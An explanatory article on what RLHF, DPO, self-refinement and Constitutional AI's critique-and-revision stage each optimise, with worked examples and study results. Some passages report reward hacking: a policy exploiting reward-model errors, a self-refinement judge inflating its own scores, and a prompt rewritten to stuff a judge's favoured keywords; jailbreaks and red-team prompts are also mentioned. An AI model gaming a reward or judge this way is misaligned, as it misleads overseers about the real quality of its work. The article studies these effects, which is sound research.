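# How self-refinement and AI feedback relate to reinforcement learning from human feedback

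## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback optimise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama among the later models trained with it. Newer methods give part of the people's work to a model. In self-refinement, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges the answers, and its judgements supply the reward for training. These methods might pursue the same objective as RLHF with cheaper judgements, or a different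 objective, and it is not obvious which of them should be called RLHF. To settle this, we need an exact account of what RLHF optimises.

In its standard form, RLHF maximises a learned estimate of what a group of labellers would choose, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### The pipeline

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The prompt is the situation, and the whole answer counts as one action.

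The usual reference case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored instructions. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to assign higher probability to example answers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the examples, which covered some 13,000 prompts.

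SFT rewards similarity to the example, so, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones. Examples are expensive too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tone or harmlessness and no single answer is correct.

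In the next stage, the SFT model produces several answers to a prompt and a person compares them. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI asked for rankings because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. It then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model whose final layer outputs a single score for an answer instead of a prediction of the next word.

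The last stage was reinforcement learning. The policy, which started as a copy of the SFT model, answered prompts from another set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### From choices to scores

A label records only that one answer beat another. Turning many such choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the standard one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y a hidden score r(y) and sets

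P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

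Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. If the reward model puts the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Now suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose the first. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

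The size of a gap therefore measures how reliably labellers pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement that every labeller notices produces a larger gap than an important one that a third of them miss.

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves those choices unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Developers set the zero point by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that example answers written by its contractors scored zero on average. Comparisons between answers to one prompt also cannot show whether an answer that scores 3 on that prompt is better than one that scores 1 on another.

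The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement as chance. A 73–27 split looks the same in the formula whether every labeller wavers or 27 in 100 firmly hold the opposite view. This matters in practice because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the scores were still useful for people outside the training group. The formula also makes mistakes vanishingly rare when the gap between two scores is large, but tired people press the wrong button at any gap. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random.

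Nothing in the loss depends on who made the choice, which is what allows RLAIF to put a model in the labeller's place.

### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy, reference).

E[r(y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. The reference is a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(policy(y) / reference(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and the whole term is called the KL penalty.

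Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy when it drifts from its starting point. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text that the reward model saw in training. Outside that range the scores are unreliable, and the policy can earn reward by exploiting their errors (reward hacking). In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty for another part of the task, keeping the text coherent and on topic.

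The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

optimum(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert gives the derivation in full, and it is short enough to sketch. The objective is the policy's average of r(y) − β log(policy(y) / reference(y)). Solve the formula above for r(y), put the result in its place, and the objective becomes

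β log Z − β · KL(policy, optimum).

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the optimum.

The target of RLHF is a reweighted copy of the reference model, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. An answer that the reference model would never give still has zero probability, however good it is, and a good but rare answer may remain fairly rare.

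### A worked example

In a simplified example, a prompt asks for something dangerous and only three answers are possible. Answer A harmfully complies, B is evasive, and C refuses and gives reasons. The reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The human labels imply rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so C beats B in 73% of comparisons and beats A in 88%.

| Answer | Reference | Reward r | Reference × exp(r) | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
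|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 28% | 7% |
| B (evasive) | 30% | 1 | 0.82 | 38% | 27% |
| C (refusal with reasons) | 10% | 2 | 0.74 | 34% | 66% |

With β = 1, the products in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.15, and dividing each product by Z gives the optimum. Labellers like C best, but B is now the most common answer because it started out three times as likely as C. The harmful answer still appears more than a quarter of the time.

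This is still the best any policy can do at that penalty strength. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 and the penalty for diverging from the reference is 0.30, for a net value of about 0.77. A policy that always gave answer C would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log(10), or 2.30. Its net value of −0.30 is worse than the 0.50 that the reference model scores without training.

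If β is halved, the trained model gives C 66% of the time. At β = 0.25, it gives C 95% of the time and the harmful answer about 0.2% of the time. The labels are the same in every case, so how often the model gives the harmful answer depends on the developer's choice of β as well as on the labellers' choices and the reference model's tendencies. Developers often set β far below 1. For two summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. A low β also lets the reward model's errors influence the trained model more.

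With real prompts nobody can list all the answers and compute Z, so training has to approach the optimum by trial and error. Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the answer more likely if its score after the penalty is above the policy's average. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. In the example, the average at the start is 0.5, so training raises the probability of C (score 2) strongly, raises that of B (score 1) slightly, and lowers that of A (score 0). As C becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the optimum all three answers have the same score after the penalty, 0.77, and shifting probability between them can't raise the average any further.

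Training may stop before a model reaches the optimum the formula describes. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum for a small model with a known reward and found a significant gap between it and the trained model after two million sampled passages, the number used in their main experiments. Longer training largely closed the gap.

### Where the people are

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores many thousands of answers, and no person needs to look at them. Ouyang and colleagues note that their dataset for this stage came "without any human labels". People had already written the example answers for SFT and made the comparisons that trained the reward model.

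Developers can collect more human comparisons of the improved policy's answers, refit the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Some early systems gathered labels continuously while the policy trained. In both cases, the reward the policy receives is still the reward model's prediction of a human choice.

The labels depend on the instructions given to labellers. OpenAI asked its contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers cared about. The reward model could learn only the priorities in the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they don't claim to have captured "human values" in any broader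 sense. The "human" in RLHF generally seems best understood as the particular people who answered a particular question.

### The same objective without a reward model

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, one can recover the reward from the policy:

r(y) = β log(optimum(y) / reference(y)) + β log Z.

In the example with β = 1, the logarithm is −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so log Z cancels and Z doesn't need to be computed.

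Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this observation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the reward model's loss and puts the policy's own log-ratios where the scores used to be:

−log σ( β log(policy(winner) / reference(winner)) − β log(policy(loser) / reference(loser)) ).

Minimising this loss over a fixed set of preference pairs makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no answers during training. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and there is enough data.

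In practice, DPO and reinforcement learning can produce different results. DPO learns from stored answers, often written by another model, while reinforcement learning scores answers that the current policy produces. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert cites several later comparisons that found DPO slightly worse, but adds that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is so much simpler. Whether DPO counts as RLHF depends on the definition, since it uses no reinforcement learning.

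### Origins

The method comes from work on games and simulated robots. Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before, mostly on much simpler tasks, but the new systems of the 2010s needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it was impractical. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, instead fitted a reward model to human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long and used that model to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The experiments also showed the danger of collecting all the labels at the start. In the video game Pong, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

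Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 and the KL penalty. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a text. Summarisation went less well, because after 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers still preferred its output, even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the training worked as designed, but it optimised for the labellers' idea of quality, which the researchers did not share.

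A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage over supervised training, about a third for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

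InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to the range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured it at about the same rate, so the model had probably not just learned the quirks of its trainers. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

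RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, so no preference model is needed.

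## What does self-refinement optimise if no weights change?

RLHF changes a model's weights, so it affects every answer the model gives afterwards. Self-refinement changes only the model's input, adding a critique and a new answer each round, so the model itself is the same after the conversation as before.

Self-refinement pushes answers towards whatever the feedback prompt asks for, without an explicit objective. Whether this improves the answers depends mostly on how well the model can find faults in its own work.

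### The loop

The standard version comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It uses one model M with fixed weights and three prompts. The generation prompt produces a first answer y₀ to the input x. The feedback prompt shows the model x and y₀ and asks for a critique, fb₀. The refinement prompt shows it the input, the answer and the critique, and asks for a better answer, y₁. The model then criticises y₁, and so on. If ‖ means that one text follows another, then

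fbₜ = M(feedback prompt ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ).

The refinement prompt includes all the earlier answers and critiques so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback includes a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. In one of their examples, the first answer was a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique was that this was slow and that the program could use the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, which the second version did.

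People set the standard by putting worked examples in the prompts. For an acronym-writing task, the researchers scored sample acronyms on five criteria, such as ease of pronunciation and relation to the title, and wrote improved versions. Three such examples showed the model what good feedback looked like. A reward model instead learns its standard from many thousands of human choices.

Nothing in the two formulas corresponds to the reward r(y), the KL penalty or a weight update. The loop normally returns the last version without checking that each new answer is better than the one before. For acronyms and dialogue, Madaan and colleagues included numerical scores in the feedback and kept the version with the highest total. Those scores act as a kind of reward, but they only select among finished answers and don't change the model's weights.

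### The original results

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model:

| Task | First answer | After refinement | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 | GPT-4 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | GPT-4 |
| Acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | GPT-4 |
| Readable code | 27.4 | 56.2 | GPT-4 (share of well-named variables) |
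| Constrained generation (using 20–30 given words) | 15.0 | 45.0 | Program |
| Faster code | 27.3 | 36.0 | Program |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Program |

The first three rows show how often GPT-4 preferred each version, so a model was judging its own output. The researchers also judged 150 examples per task themselves, in blind comparisons. They preferred the refined version 75% to 21% for sentiment, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, and the rest were ties. So the improvement on these tasks was probably real, although independent judges would have provided better evidence.

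The Self-Refine paper tested how much the critiques contributed by replacing specific feedback with generic advice, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", or removing it. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. The effect was smaller for acronyms, where GPT-3.5 scored 56.4 with specific feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 48.0 with none. Its first attempts had scored 41.6, so rewriting without feedback accounted for over 40% of the gain achieved with specific feedback.

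Self-refinement barely improved mathematics scores because the critiques missed most of the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although only about 75% of its first answers were correct, so at least three-quarters of its wrong answers must have received the same feedback. When an outside source told GPT-3.5 which answers were wrong, its score rose from 64.1 to 68.9. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements from the mathematics and code-speed tasks. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested a bad fix in 61%. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%.

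### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested this by having models answer, criticise their answers and answer again for up to two rounds. Without outside help, accuracy fell. GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to have led it to switch to another option.

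Earlier studies had reported gains on the same datasets, but Huang and colleagues found that the loops in those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on the everyday questions. But even random guessing would raise accuracy under it, because the loop changes only wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with Self-Refine's constrained generation task. The first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all the given words, but the feedback prompt told it to check for missing ones. With the full instruction in the first prompt, ChatGPT scored 81.8 on its first attempt, compared with the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Refining these better first attempts lowered the score to 75.1. Much of the apparent self-correction on this task probably came from the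 feedback prompt giving the model an instruction that the first prompt had not stated clearly.

Self-refinement also takes more computation, since three rounds of criticism and rewriting require seven calls to the model instead of one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares this loop with taking the most common answer from seven independent attempts, a method known as self-consistency. With the same number of calls, Self-Refine did worse than self-consistency in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Independent attempts also beat successive ones on mathematics and coding in several families of reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this mainly to successive attempts exploring fewer different solutions.

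Voting only works when separate attempts can arrive at the same answer, so it is little use for essays or dialogue. Madaan and colleagues found that human judges preferred the refined output to all four of ChatGPT's independent samples. Refinement may therefore be worth the extra computation on open-ended writing, even if it isn't on arithmetic.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in fields from law to mathematics. Each problem had a checklist averaging about ten items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item. The models had up to five turns. In one condition they revised without feedback, and in another they were told which checklist items they had failed. The table shows some of these results beside those of Huang and colleagues.

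| Model and test | First answer | Revised alone | Revised with outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, RefineBench | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, RefineBench | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RefineBench | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

The last column makes the models look somewhat better than they are, since on RefineBench the help came from the checklist used to grade them. In a more informative test, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking which items it had failed, and its score still rose from 29.5 to 75.8. The model could usually check and fix its answer when it had the criteria, but it did not work them out on its own.

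If so, revision should work best where the standard is obvious and checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in five more recent models. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Unaided revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94% on this task and removed about two-thirds of errors on average across the models. It made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13% on harder reasoning and knowledge tests. Gains on those tests were smaller, and two models got slightly worse on one of them. The study did not compare revision with repeated sampling using the same amount of compute.

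A much more elaborate loop also worked on Olympiad proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) prompted a model to write a proof, improve it, and then check it strictly, reporting errors without fixing them. The model could review the error report and drop false alarms before revising. The loop accepted a proof only after the proof had passed five separate checks. Without tools, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an outside evaluation, models had scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. The two approaches were not matched for compute, and Huang and Yang ran their loop several times to get a correct solution. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that models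 cannot correct their own reasoning.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps to reconcile these findings. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H.

Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right, so there were few right answers to lose. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

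A stronger model therefore has to spoil a smaller share of its correct answers to gain from revision. If it is right 95% of the time and repairs 35% of its errors, it must spoil fewer than 2% of its correct answers. Zhang found that unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. In an experiment with 11 models on BoolQ, accuracy fell more when the prompt pressed harder for a change of answer.

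None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the numbers may be different now. But self-refinement has depended on good criticism in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

### Is there a hidden objective?

A self-refinement loop might behave as if it had a reward function even when it has none. If each critique lists changes that would improve the score and each rewrite follows the critique, the score should tend to rise.

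In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) study a small regression problem in which the context contains several answers to one question, each with a reward. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use this context to improve its output just as one step of training on the Bradley-Terry loss would, but without changing its weights. With two answers, a single attention layer with two heads is enough. One head picks out the answer with the higher reward, and the other averages the answers, weighting each by how close it is to the current prediction.

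The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so ChatGPT and other trained models may not have them. It also relies on numerical rewards, while Self-Refine mostly supplies written criticism. Still, the proof explains why bad critiques are so harmful, since in this setting a wrong reward acts like a wrong training label. Wang and colleagues also tried self-checking against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In one case it cut the attacks' success rate from 95% to 2%. Huang and colleagues had suggested that models can recognise an inappropriate answer more reliably than a flaw in their own reasoning, which would make safety a better use for self-refinement than mathematics.

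If the loop does follow the critic's scores, it can also exploit the critic's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found this without any training. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 on a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style, and the author rewrote the essay. The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score every version with the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same essay from a single run.

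With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving or fell after the first rewrite.

One of the published runs shows how this can happen. The judge criticised an essay for lacking vivid sensory description and gave it 5 for detail. The rewrite was mostly a paraphrase that added little new detail. For example, "The wind was howling so loudly" became "The wind howled loudly". In its next report, the judge listed vivid sensory description among the essay's strengths and raised the score for detail to 8.

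Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each version without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation did not come simply from using a model as judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and it widened as that shared history grew longer. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds.

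The researchers suspect that author and judge have the same blind spots because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without the history was also the same model and did not inflate its scores. A judge that has just read its own advice may assume that the author followed it, though the experiment did not test this. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem, with inflated scores but no fall in the human ratings. The study shows that reward hacking can happen in a refinement loop, but it covers only one kind of writing and two models that are now old, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

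RLHF limits this kind of drift with a KL penalty, but self-refinement has no equivalent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising against an imperfect score: changing the weights, selecting among outputs and rewriting the prompt. Selection has a built-in limit. For example, choosing the best of four independent samples can shift the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. Rewriting text has no such general limit, because a single added line can greatly change a model's behaviour.

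The damage from an ordinary refinement loop ends with the conversation, but it can last longer if the loop rewrites a stored prompt that the model will use again. Wahi reports that one such rewrite raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords and the new prompt told the model to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The loop had optimised the prompt for the judge without changing any of the model's weights.

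### Models that have already been through RLHF

Many of the models in these experiments, including ChatGPT, had already been trained with RLHF. That training probably helps, because self-refinement needs a model that follows instructions. Madaan and colleagues also tried Vicuna-13B, a smaller model fine-tuned on conversations. It often failed to give feedback in the required format, and when the researchers gave it good feedback, it tended to repeat its old answer or invent a conversation.

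Self-refinement is not a form of RLHF, even when the model was previously trained with RLHF, because the process collects no human comparisons, fits no reward model and updates no policy. If a model's training history were enough, every conversation with ChatGPT would count as RLHF. The weights change only if a developer later trains the model on its revised answers.

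## What does training on a model's own revisions optimise?

Developers can fine-tune a model on its own revised answers. The model should then give straight away the kind of answer that it used to reach only by criticising and rewriting a first attempt. The best-known example of this critique-and-revision training is the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm.

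Training on a model's own revisions optimises similarity to the revised answers. The loss contains no reward, so the model learns to copy the reviser's mistakes as closely as its improvements. The training comes closer to reinforcement learning when a filter or score determines each revision's weight in the loss.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model they had trained by RLHF on human comparisons of helpfulness alone, so it tended to help with harmful requests too. They gave it red-team prompts, which are written to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may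 be against the law. Finally, they prompt it to remove the harmful content, and its new answer advises against hacking.

For each prompt, the model criticised and rewrote its response four times. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, which the researchers called a constitution. They wrote the principles ad hoc for the experiment, and many overlap. They also put worked examples in the prompts, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision.

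People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a model generated the rest. Four revisions for each prompt makes about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers added two ordinary answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 human-written prompts about harmless tasks. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had not been through RLHF, on this mixture. The harmlessness examples paired the original prompt with a revised answer and left out the critique.

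Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The researchers warn that the reward models were less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are less certain. Using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores.

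Critiques made surprisingly little difference for large models in Constitutional AI. When the researchers asked for a rewrite directly, these models did about as well as before, although small models produced more harmful revisions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. In Self-Refine, by contrast, some tasks depended heavily on the feedback. Critiques probably mattered less in Constitutional AI because its rewrite prompt already names the kind of content to remove.

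Crowdworkers then talked to the fine-tuned model and compared its answers with those of other models. They found it less harmful than the helpful model that had written its training data, but also less helpful. It was more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues saw this fine-tuning as preparation for a second stage, reinforcement learning.

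People wrote the principles, the worked examples and some of the prompts, and the helpful model had been trained on human comparisons. But the training data included no human labels for which of two revisions was less harmful.

### Imitation without a reward

Fine-tuning on revisions uses the ordinary SFT loss, −log policy(y), averaged over the revised answers y. Let q(y) be the probability that answering and then revising produces y. The average loss is

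H(q) + KL(q, policy).

H(q), the entropy of the revised answers, measures how varied they are. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss is lowest when the policy equals q. Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* in the RLHF textbook gives the same decomposition for any model trained on a fixed teacher's outputs.

RLHF also minimises a KL divergence, but with the policy as the first argument and the reweighted reference model, which is the target, as the second. The order matters when a model can't match its target exactly. Imitation penalises the model most for assigning very low probability to something the reviser writes, whereas RLHF penalises it most for giving answers that have very low probability under the target.

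In the earlier example, the model gave the harmful answer A 60% of the time, the evasive answer B 30% and the reasoned refusal C 10%. Suppose a reviser turns A into C 80% of the time and B into C 50% of the time, and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. After revision, 12% of the answers are A, 15% are B and 73% are C.

| Answer | Before revision | Imitation target | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 |
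|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 60% | 12% | 28% | 7% |
| B (evasive) | 30% | 15% | 38% | 27% |
| C (refusal with reasons) | 10% | 73% | 34% | 66% |

The imitation target does not depend on the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If labellers started to prefer evasive answers, the RLHF columns would shift towards B, but the imitation target would stay at 73% C.

The imitation target can still be scored on RLHF's objective, but the result depends on β, which imitation training does not use. The target's average reward is 1.61 and its divergence from the original model is 1.15. With β = 1, its net value is 0.46, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.50. With β = 0.5, it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.06.

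The target also depends on which revisions the developer keeps. Bai and colleagues mention the final revisions in their overview, but when they describe the method, they say they trained on revisions from all four steps. If the reviser in the example kept the same rates for four rounds, C would make up 98% of the final revisions and 89% of the revisions from all four rounds combined.

Bai and colleagues say that the main purpose of this stage is to change the distribution of answers before reinforcement learning, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration. Changing the reference can have a large effect. If the model with 12% A, 15% B and 73% C becomes the new reference, the same rewards with β = 1 give an optimum of 2% A, 7% B and 91% C, compared with 28% A from the original reference.

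### When imitation approximates reinforcement learning

Suppose each answer y in the training data has a reward R(y) of zero or more, such as 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Developers can multiply each example's loss by its reward. With 0-or-1 rewards, this means deleting the failures. This weighted fine-tuning has a precise connection to reinforcement learning.

Provided that the data could include any answer the policy gives, the policy's expected reward equals an average over the data:

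E_policy[R(y)] = E_data[R(y) · policy(y) / data(y)].

For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Putting policy(y) / data(y) in place of x gives

E_policy[R(y)] ≥ E_data[R(y) · log policy(y)] + constant.

The constant is the average of R(y) · (1 − log data(y)) over the data, so the policy can't change it. Weighted fine-tuning maximises the other term on the right, and so raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) bases the claim in its title on this bound, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof step by step.

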